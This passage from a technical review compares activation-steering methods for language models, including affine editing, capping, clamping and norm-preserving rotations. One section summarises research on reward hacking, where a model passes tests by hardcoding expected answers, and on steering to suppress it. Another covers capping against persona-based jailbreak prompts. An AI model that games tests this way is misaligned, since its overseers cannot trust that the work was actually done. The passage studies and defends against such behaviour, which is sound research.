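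Affine concept editing, introduced in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), replaces zero with a reference measured from examples. Let p₋ be the average component over examples without the concept and p₊ the average over examples with it. The edit is then

h ← h − ps + (p₋ + α(p₊ − p₋))s

In the sentiment example, α = 0 gives every token a component of 20, α = 0.5 gives 25 and α = 1 gives 30. The coefficient sets how much of the concept a token ends up with, measured against known examples, whereas in ordinary addition it sets how much to add, so α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Computing p₋ and p₊ at the steered layer calibrates the target for that layer, but the target is the same for every token, whatever its norm.

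Zero can be a poor target, even when it is well centred, if negative values have a meaning of their own. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note that removing the component needs no coefficient but fails in such cases. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found that two contrasting sets of prompts had components of opposite sign along the direction that separated them. Zero lies between the two sets, so removal weakens both. A researcher who removed the component only to reduce positive sentiment would also make negative sentences less negative, while capping it at zero would leave those sentences unchanged.

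Vu and Nguyen also object that removal allows no partial suppression. That is true of the standard formula, but multiplying the removed part by a number between 0 and 1 makes the suppression partial. Removing half of each component, h ← h − 0.5ps, would change the components of the three tokens in the first example from −5, 2 and 30 to −2.5, 1 and 15. The size of the edit still adjusts to the norm.

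More general affine methods replace the single direction with a matrix computed from the data. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a matrix that maps a source concept onto a target concept. If the target is constant, the formula reduces to LEACE, an established method for erasing a concept. According to the paper, the edit is meaningful only where the source concept has a linear trace at the chosen layer. This is worth checking for simpler edits too. If p has the same average on new examples with and without the concept, changing p is unlikely to control that concept.

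### Activation capping along a persona direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limit p to keep a chat model in its usual persona. They asked three models to play 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle, and averaged the residual vectors over each character's answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's default persona minus the average for the characters. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the default end of this axis when they helped with code, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

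Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although the version they use is a floor. It raises the component to τ when it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To choose τ, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was also close to the average for the default persona. If the projections of ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor, so the edit is frequent but usually small.

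Lu and colleagues had to apply the floor at several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A percentile is convenient for setting limits across so many layers because it adjusts to the scale of the projections at each layer.

They tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic, although they also checked the settings in separate case studies.

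### Do selective edits do less damage than addition?

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared constant addition with two selective edits in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. They took both the steering direction and a boundary m between desirable and undesirable activations from a classifier.

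Both selective edits change a token only if p is below m. One sets the component to a target based on the desirable examples. The other reflects it across the boundary:

h ← h + 2α(m − p)s

Suppose m = 10, the target is 20 and α = 1. The first edit moves a token at −5 to 20, and the second moves it to 25. A token at 9, just short of the boundary, moves to 20 with the first edit but only to 11 with the second.

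At their best settings, all three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion. But constant addition lowered scores on three general benchmarks and caused the most repetition over several turns of conversation. Reflection preserved the models' abilities best. Setting a target did nearly as well, except when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty. In that case, ordinary tokens from the benchmark prompts lay around or below the boundary, so the edit moved many of them to the target, as it did the token at 9.

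Reflection was also a little weaker than setting a target. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, reflection raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5%, while setting a target raised it to 81.2%.

These results favour selective edits but don't show why they work better. Both edits skip tokens above the boundary and vary the size of the change below it. Adding a constant vector only to tokens below the boundary would show how much of the benefit comes from skipping alone.

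Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found much less difference between selective edits and addition. They studied reward hacking, where a model passes a programming task's tests without doing the task properly, such as by writing the expected answers into the code. They steered Qwen3.5 27B at layer 35 on 30 tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly, and measured its ability on the original versions of those tasks.

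The table shows some of their results. The "hacking" direction separates reasoning that leads to a hack from reasoning that rejects one. The "rules" direction comes from passages where the model refers to written rules against hacking.

| Edit | Hacked the impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
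| Hacking direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Hacking direction, add −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Hacking direction, add −6 | 0% | 77% |
| Rules direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 73% |
| Rules direction, add 8 | 3% | 72% |

Caps and constant additions both nearly eliminated hacking, and the floor was less effective. The solve rates are too imprecise to distinguish the methods, because each comes from only 60 runs. For example, a rate of 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 83%.

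A cap at zero removes every positive component along the hacking direction, yet the model still hacked in 10% of runs, and only lower caps brought the rate close to zero. This suggests that zero isn't a neutral reference value for this direction, though 10% is only six runs.

In a larger test on 309 written tasks outside programming, Meek and colleagues used vectors trained separately for each kind of edit. Without steering, 42% of the answers were hacks and 4% were degenerate.

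| Edit with a trained vector | Hacks | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Add 24 | 12% | 6% |

The milder cap did no visible damage, but addition worked better for getting hacking down to the lowest levels. The limits also had to change for these tasks because the components were distributed differently. The floor along the rules direction was 40, compared with at most 16.5 for the programming tasks. A fixed limit can therefore be wrong for a new kind of text, even at the same layer of the same model.

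The two studies may disagree because selective edits help mainly when steering has to be strong. With α = 1, Herbster and colleagues' constant vector moves every token by the whole gap between the desirable and undesirable examples. Meek and colleagues needed to add only −2 along the hacking direction to reduce hacking to 3%. But these lengths come from different models, so comparing them properly would require the models' residual norms.

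### Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

The same edits work on features from a sparse autoencoder. The encoder gives each feature j an activation f_j, which is zero for most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the residual vector by adding up the features' directions d_j, each multiplied by its activation. To clamp a feature, a researcher replaces f_j with a chosen value t before decoding. This changes the decoder's output by

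(t − f_j)d_j

which is the target formula with f_j in place of p. The two measurements differ, because the encoder has its own weights and f_j is usually not the projection of h onto d_j.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses a more general version, which replaces f_j with m·f_j + b. Setting m = 0 clamps the feature to b, while setting b = 0 multiplies its current activation by m. For a feature with activations of 0, 2 and 30 at three tokens, m = 0 and b = 10 gives 10, 10 and 10, whereas m = 0.5 and b = 0 gives 0, 1 and 15. Clamping needs the same calibration as any other fixed target, but multiplying doesn't, because the change is proportional to the current activation. The paper applies the edit to robot control, so it provides little evidence of how well the edit works in language models.

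If the researcher edits an autoencoder feature and puts the decoded vector back into the model, the edit also discards everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This happens even when m = 1 and b = 0, which leaves every feature unchanged. Adding only (t − f_j)d_j to the original activation h avoids this loss.

### Keeping steered activations in their normal range

A researcher can also add a vector as usual and then correct any component that falls outside a chosen range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers Gemma 2 2B on toxicity, fear and sadness, does this by clamping the component between γ_min and γ_max. With a range of 0 to 20, adding 8 to tokens with components of −5, 2 and 30 gives 3, 10 and 38, and the clamp then reduces 38 to 20. The lower limit can only raise a component, so it removes only what points away from the feature, although the paper describes it as a way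 to suppress traces of the feature that were already present.

*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the largest coefficient α that keeps the steered activation close enough to activations from prompts that show the desired behaviour. It measures closeness with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations in each direction and allows for correlations. The limit is the distance that covers 95% of the example activations. Setting the distance equal to this limit gives a quadratic equation in α, which IDS can solve directly at every token and layer.

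Suppose there is only one dimension, and the desired examples follow a bell curve with an average component of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The 95% range then ends at about 15.9. The largest permitted α brings every token to that value, including the token at 30, which has to move back. IDS is therefore the same here as setting a target at the upper edge of the normal range. With more dimensions, a token's deviation in the other dimensions also counts toward the permitted distance, so a token that is unusual in those dimensions gets a lower target. If no α brings the token into the range, IDS chooses the one that gets it closest.

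Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with constant addition and with MERA, a method that sets a floor. In their notation, MERA adds αv with

α = max(0, (λ − ⟨v, h⟩) / ‖v‖²)

which raises the component along v to λ/‖v‖ if it is lower. The table averages their results over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, for open-ended answers on two tasks. The score is the share of unaligned answers that steering corrected, and it is negative for a model that steering made worse.

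| Method | Short-term rewards: score | Perplexity | Hallucination: score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Floor (MERA) | 0.49 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| Constant addition, α = 1 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 4.2 |

On these tasks the simple floor did about as well as IDS. On a third task it did clearly worse. Its average perplexity rose to 14.5, compared with 5.8 for IDS, and some of its text collapsed into repeated fragments. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated λ on a spam-detection dataset, so the limit may have been wrong for that task. If they used the same λ at every layer, the floor λ/‖v‖ would also have been lower wherever v was longer. Raw steering vectors tend to be longer where the residual norm is larger, and an even effect requires a higher floor there.

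The low scores for constant addition are less informative than they look because IDS steered much more strongly in total. In Gemma 2 2B, the coefficient averaged over layers and tokens was 0.08 for constant addition, but 0.33 and 0.21 for IDS on the two tasks. A larger constant coefficient might have closed some of the gap in scores.

IDS also checks the normal range only along the principal components that explain 40% of the variance, because distances become unreliable in too many dimensions. A steered activation can pass this test and still be very unusual in the directions that IDS leaves out.

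## Rotations that keep the norm, and tests of whether keeping it helps

Adding a steering vector to the residual vector changes both its length and its direction, as does setting the residual vector's component along a chosen direction. Norm-preserving edits change only the direction. Their proponents argue that this gives better control and damages the text less. In the most closely controlled experiment on the question, however, strong steering did more damage when the norm was held fixed than when it was allowed to grow.

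### Three ways to turn a residual vector

The simplest norm-preserving edit adds the vector as usual and then rescales the result to the old length r:

h ← r · (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖

With r = 50, α = 20 and a concept score of zero, the sum has a norm of 53.9, and the edit multiplies it by 0.93. Rescaling doesn't change the direction of the sum, so the edit turns the activation by 21.8°, the same angle as plain addition. The edit is therefore just as uneven across tokens with different norms.

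Angular Steering, the method that Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, rotates the vector within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering direction. The other axis, b₂, is perpendicular to it and captures how the direction varies from layer to layer. The edit takes the part of h that lies in the plane, h_P, keeps its length ρ, and points it at a chosen angle φ:

h ← h − h_P + ρ(cos φ · b₁ + sin φ · b₂)

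If h = (3, 4, 12) and the first two coordinates form the plane, the norm r is 13 and the length in the plane, ρ, is 5. An angle of 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and an angle of 180° gives (−5, 0, 12), both with norm 13. The third coordinate never changes, so the concept score can't exceed ρ/r, which is 0.38 here. A vector with little of its length in the plane barely turns, whatever the angle. Vu and Nguyen apply the edit after every normalization step, twice per block, so these small turns have many chances to take effect.

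You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, instead turn h straight towards s along the shortest arc. If θ is the angle between h and s, and t is the fraction of it to cover, the edit is

h ← (sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ) · h + (sin(tθ) / sin θ) · rs

With t = 0.25, a token at 90° to the steering direction moves to 67.5°, and one at 120° moves to 90°, whatever their norms. You and colleagues calculate t separately for each token. Aparin and Gaintseva use a simpler version that takes every token to the same concept score γ:

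h ← r(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u)

As before, u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s.

### The case for keeping the norm

Vu and Nguyen argue that because RMSNorm rescales every vector to a standard length before each sublayer, direction carries the information, and a steering method should change only direction. They also point out that residual norms grow with depth, which makes additive coefficients hard to tune, whereas an angle means the same thing in every layer.

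The argument about RMSNorm is strongest where Vu and Nguyen apply their edit. They rotate the normalized copy, which the sublayer uses without further normalization. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 64 to a copy of length 64 would make the sublayer's input 41% longer than usual. In the residual stream, as Vu and Nguyen note, the next normalization removes any extra length. RMSNorm is therefore a good reason to control the angle but a weak reason to control the length of the stream.

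You et al. edit the residual stream itself. They measured its norm on true and false answers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found average differences of less than 1% at every layer, which they take as support for edits that change only direction. But the measurement only shows that the norm doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, and changing the norm could still help or harm the text for other reasons.

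Their steering results were good. The table gives average accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The open-ended score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unsteered | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| Constant addition | 40.5% | 49.7% |
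| Spherical Steering | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, unsteered | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| Constant addition | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 51.6% | 77.8% |

These results can't be credited to keeping the norm, because Spherical Steering also has a gate that sets how far each token turns. The gate computes −tanh(20c) and leaves the token alone if the result is below a threshold. Above the threshold, t rises towards a set maximum. With the threshold of −0.05 and maximum of 0.6 that You et al. used for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a token with c = −0.05 turns by 43° and ends up with a score of 0.65, while a token with c = 0.05 doesn't turn at all. Constant addition has no gate and changes every token, so the gate alone could account for much of the gap in the table.

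*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reuses the method and similarly warns that some of its rotation results mix the effects of the geometry and the gate, because the gate opened by different amounts for different steering directions. It includes no test of rotation without the gate.

You et al. made one comparison with the gate off. (The paper gives the gate's threshold in this test as 0.999, but under its own formula that would stop nearly all steering, so −0.999 was probably intended.) They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 14, using ten strengths of each method, and measured the effective rank of the residual vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. Steering lowers this rank, and when rotation and addition had each lowered it by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation. This is better evidence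 for rotation, but an equal loss of rank doesn't mean that both methods turned the vectors by the same angle, and they also distribute their turns differently across tokens.

Keeping the norm didn't protect the text from strong steering either. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, You and colleagues raised the maximum fraction of the angle step by step at layer 24:

| Maximum fraction | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
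|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 48.8% | 96.5% |
| 0.6 | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.0 | 96.9% | 11.7% |

At the highest setting, the model was nearly always truthful because it rarely gave any information.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), which steers models away from several categories of harm, offers more direct support for norm preservation. Its spherical update handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive update that let the norm change. However, the additive update moves along a tangent to the sphere, so if both steps had the same length, it also turned the vector less. A step of half the vector's norm turns it by 28.6° along the arc but by 26.6° along the tangent.

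Angular Steering, which rotates in a fixed plane, did less well in an outside comparison by Xenos and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their improved steering vectors. They counted only settings that kept the text fluent and on task. On a 100-point scale for expressing emotions, Angular Steering raised the scores of three models by only 1.6 to 4 points, while ordinary difference-of-means vectors, scaled to each token's norm, raised them by 42 to 56. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the norm. If Angular Steering was applied at only one layer, the limit ρ/r may explain much of its weak effect.

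### Does Angular Steering change the norm?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, blame some failures of Angular Steering on its implementation, which they say distorts the norm. They use a standard rotation matrix instead and prove that it keeps the norm. They also steer only at layers where the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts have components of opposite sign along the steering direction.

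Dang and Ngo's claim about distortion doesn't follow from the formula above, which is the one they criticize. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the edit replaces a part of length ρ with another of the same length in the same plane, so the norm can't change. They argue that the norm changes even at φ = 0 unless h_P already points along b₁, but that is the condition for leaving h itself unchanged, which is stricter than keeping its length. In the toy example, (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), a different vector with the same norm. Errors in the code could still change the norm in practice.

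Angular Steering and Selective Steering differ mainly in what the angle means. Angular Steering rotates each token's vector to the same angle in the plane, while Selective Steering's rotation matrix turns each vector by the same angle from its starting position. An angle of zero therefore changes most vectors under Angular Steering and none under Selective Steering.

Selective Steering produced more coherent text than Angular Steering. Dang and Ngo tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, at 10° intervals around the full circle. Perplexity never exceeded their threshold of 2.0 with Selective Steering but often did with Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, but Selective Steering ranked first or second in every model on a compression test that detects repetition. Because the two methods differ in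 which layers they steer and in what the angle means, but probably not in their effect on the norm, these results are little evidence about whether preserving the norm helps.

### Six methods at the same concept score

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their experiment to separate the effects of angle and norm. They steered the same seven models towards truthfulness, non-toxicity and positive sentiment, intervening three-quarters of the way through the layers. They used two datasets for sentiment. For each dataset, they computed one direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it in all six methods.

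| Method | Edited vector | Keeps the norm | Same concept score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | h + αs | no | no |
| Rescaled addition | h + αs, rescaled to length r | yes | no |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned towards s by a set angle | yes | no |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α computed for each token | no | yes |
| Spherical edit | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u) | yes | yes |
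| Scaled spherical edit | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u) | only if β = 1 | yes |

They set the target score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For methods that use one setting for all tokens, they searched for the value that brought the average score to the target.

Matched addition uses the formula given earlier for the coefficient that takes a token to a target score, α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c). The new norm is r√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²). For tokens with norm 50, the formulas give:

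| Starting score c | α for γ = 0.3 | New norm | α for γ = 0.7 | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20.6 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| 0 | 15.7 | 52.4 | 49.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 | 69.7 |
| 0.5 | −11.4 | 45.4 | 17.4 | 60.6 |

The coefficient is negative there because the token starts above the target. At γ = 0.3, matched addition lengthens a typical vector by about 5%, so it nearly coincides with the spherical edit. At γ = 0.7, it lengthens the vector by about 40%. The two edited vectors still point in exactly the same direction, so comparing them isolates the effect of the norm.

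Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage by dividing the steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens by the unsteered model's perplexity. They also tested general knowledge with 300 MMLU questions.

### Is the concept in the direction or in the length?

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to recognize each concept from the raw residual vectors, from the same vectors scaled to unit length, or from the norm alone. Accuracy with unit vectors was within 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with raw vectors in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

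Raw and unit vectors match closely in Llama and Qwen partly because the norm varies little. Last-token norms in these models typically differ by less than 10%, so scaling the vectors to one length hardly changes how they compare. Gemma 2 9B is a stronger test because its norms vary widely. Its probes were less accurate overall, but removing the length still changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. For sentiment, accuracy was 71.6% with raw vectors, 71.0% with unit vectors and 48.8% with the norm alone.

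These results support the proponents' view that concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment are encoded mainly in an activation's direction. They don't show whether an edit should keep the norm, because the norm can affect later computation without encoding the concept.

### What changed when only the norm differed

Rescaling after a constant addition made little difference to perplexity or the steering results over the range of targets.

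The result was different for the edits that bring every token to the same score. At low targets, matched addition and the spherical edit performed about equally. At high targets, the spherical edit raised perplexity far more and lowered MMLU accuracy further, although both edits gave every token the same direction. The two were comparable on average on the steering tasks.

The scaled spherical edit confirms that length was responsible, since β changes only the length. The table gives the average perplexity ratio, where 1 means no damage.

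| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The 1.8-fold drop in perplexity from a 20% longer vector came at γ = 0.7, where the text was ruined at either length. If the unsteered perplexity were 10, steering would raise it to 1,518 with the original length and 835 with the longer one. At γ = 0.3, where the model still predicts text reasonably well, the extra length lowered perplexity by only about 1%.

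With β = 1, the average improvement on the steering tasks was 6.0 percentage points at γ = 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.7, so there is no reason to go as high as 0.7 for these tasks. The norm therefore matters most at strengths that a researcher would avoid anyway. At γ = 0.5, the most relevant target in practice, a 20% longer vector reduced perplexity by 22% and slightly improved the task results.

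The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, was more fragile. At γ = 0.5, its ratio was 19.2 with the original length and 11.2 with the longer vector.

### Why might a longer vector help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for other content. The normalized copy is the same at every value of β, so this can be true only if later outputs displace less of that content when the vector is longer.

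Suppose a vector with norm 50 starts perpendicular to s. At γ = 0.7, the spherical edit shrinks the vector's old content from length 50 to 35.7, while matched addition adds the steering component and leaves the old content at 50. Training has fitted the size of later layers' outputs to a stream of the usual length, so after the spherical edit these outputs are too large relative to the old content. Setting β = 1.2 brings the old content up to length 42.8, which removes about half of the mismatch.

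If this explanation is right, the best β should be 1/√(1 − γ²), which restores the old content to its original length. That value is 1.01, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.40 for the four targets. The table fits this prediction fairly well. A β of 0.9 or 1.0 worked best at the lowest target, and 1.2, the largest value tested, worked best at the two highest. But at γ = 0.3, 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity more often than 1.0 or 1.1, so restoring the old content probably explains only part of the benefit. Testing values of β up to 1.6 at γ = 0.7 would show whether perplexity stops improving near 1.4.

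Aparin and Gaintseva also tested how sensitive the model is to the direction of the part of the activation that doesn't affect the concept score. When they turned this part by 0.2 radians (11.5°), keeping the norm and the concept score fixed, perplexity rose by about a further 22%. Turning it towards directions in which activations vary a lot did more damage than turning it towards random ones. Additions and spherical edits avoid this damage because they don't change the direction of this part. Angular Steering does change it, because it also changes the component along b₂.

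### Why did rescaling a constant addition change so little?

The explanation based on old content is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that adding a constant vector causes almost no rise in perplexity. A constant vector that brings an ordinary token to a score of 0.7 also lengthens it by about 40%, and rescaling then shrinks the old content just as the spherical edit does, so one would expect a similar rise in perplexity.

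The strengths may not have been equal, because the constant coefficient was tuned on activations from the evaluation data and may give a lower average score on Wikipedia text. Length has almost no effect at a score of 0.3, so rescaling would matter much less if the Wikipedia tokens scored well below 0.7. Scores also vary between tokens under a constant addition, so some tokens keep most of their old content even when the average is high. Reporting the scores on the Wikipedia passages would show whether unequal strengths are enough to explain the result.

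The first token is another possible cause. Suppose its residual vector has norm 2,000 and a concept score of zero. Adding a constant vector of length 49 turns it by 1.4°, and rescaling changes its length by less than 0.1%. Matched addition and the spherical edit both turn it by 44°, which could disturb the attention sink just as norm-scaled addition could.

Whether this happened depends on which positions Aparin and Gaintseva edited. They describe editing every token position during generation, but in a perplexity test the model only processes existing text. The steering could affect perplexity only if they also edited tokens in the passages. Presumably they edited all of them, including the first, but they don't say so, nor do they say that they skipped the first token. The rest of this argument is therefore an inference.

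Bad predictions at the first position alone could not account for the damage. Even if the log loss there rose by 20, the average over a 512-token passage would rise by only 0.04, which increases perplexity by 4%. The first token would have to affect later predictions through attention, because of a distorted key or value in the last quarter of the layers.

Turning the first token also can't easily explain the gap between matched addition and the spherical edit, because both turn it to the same direction. Its vector has length 2,801 after matched addition and 2,000 after the spherical edit, and ordinary sublayer outputs are too small to change either vector's direction much. The token's keys and values should therefore be nearly the same in both cases, at least until the final layers cancel the massive activation. Any harm from turning the token probably also occurs with matched addition,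 which did comparatively well.

The effect on the first token may better explain the poor results of fixed-angle rotation. Fixed-angle rotation turns the first token as far as any other, while rescaled addition leaves it almost unchanged. Both methods keep the norm, and Aparin and Gaintseva tuned them to the same average score, yet fixed-angle rotation caused much higher perplexity at high targets.

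But ordinary tokens could also produce this gap. For example, three tokens with norm 50 might have starting scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Turning each by 44.4° gives scores of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.96, while adding a vector of length 49 gives 0.48, 0.70 and 0.86, with or without rescaling. Rotation turns the token that started at 0.5 much further towards the concept than addition does, leaving only 27% of the token's length for other content, compared with 50% after addition. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference between these methods to how the turns are distributed over tokens, and the first token may be an extreme case of this.

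Repeating the perplexity test with the first token left unedited would distinguish between these explanations. If fixed-angle rotation then performed about as well as rescaled addition, the first token would be the main cause. If the gap between matched addition and the spherical edit remained, the residual stream norm at ordinary tokens would have to matter.

### How far the comparison reaches

Aparin and Gaintseva steered at a single layer in each model, with only a quarter of the layers after it. An edit at an earlier layer would leave more later outputs to displace old content, so the norm could matter more there. They used one random seed and two divisions of the data. They don't explain why their counts of how often each β worked best add up to 70, when the design gives only 56 combinations of model, dataset and division.

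The experiment tested only difference-of-means directions for forms of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. A direction with less unrelated content might allow larger turns before the text deteriorates. The experiment also had no gate, so it didn't test Spherical Steering as You and colleagues use it. Their gate leaves many tokens unchanged. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the open-ended score held up at full strength with the gate, but without it the score fell sharply once the fraction exceeded 0.6. To test directly whether Spherical Steering gains anything from keeping the norm, one could compare it with a gated version of matched addition that turns the same tokens by the same angles but lets their norms grow.
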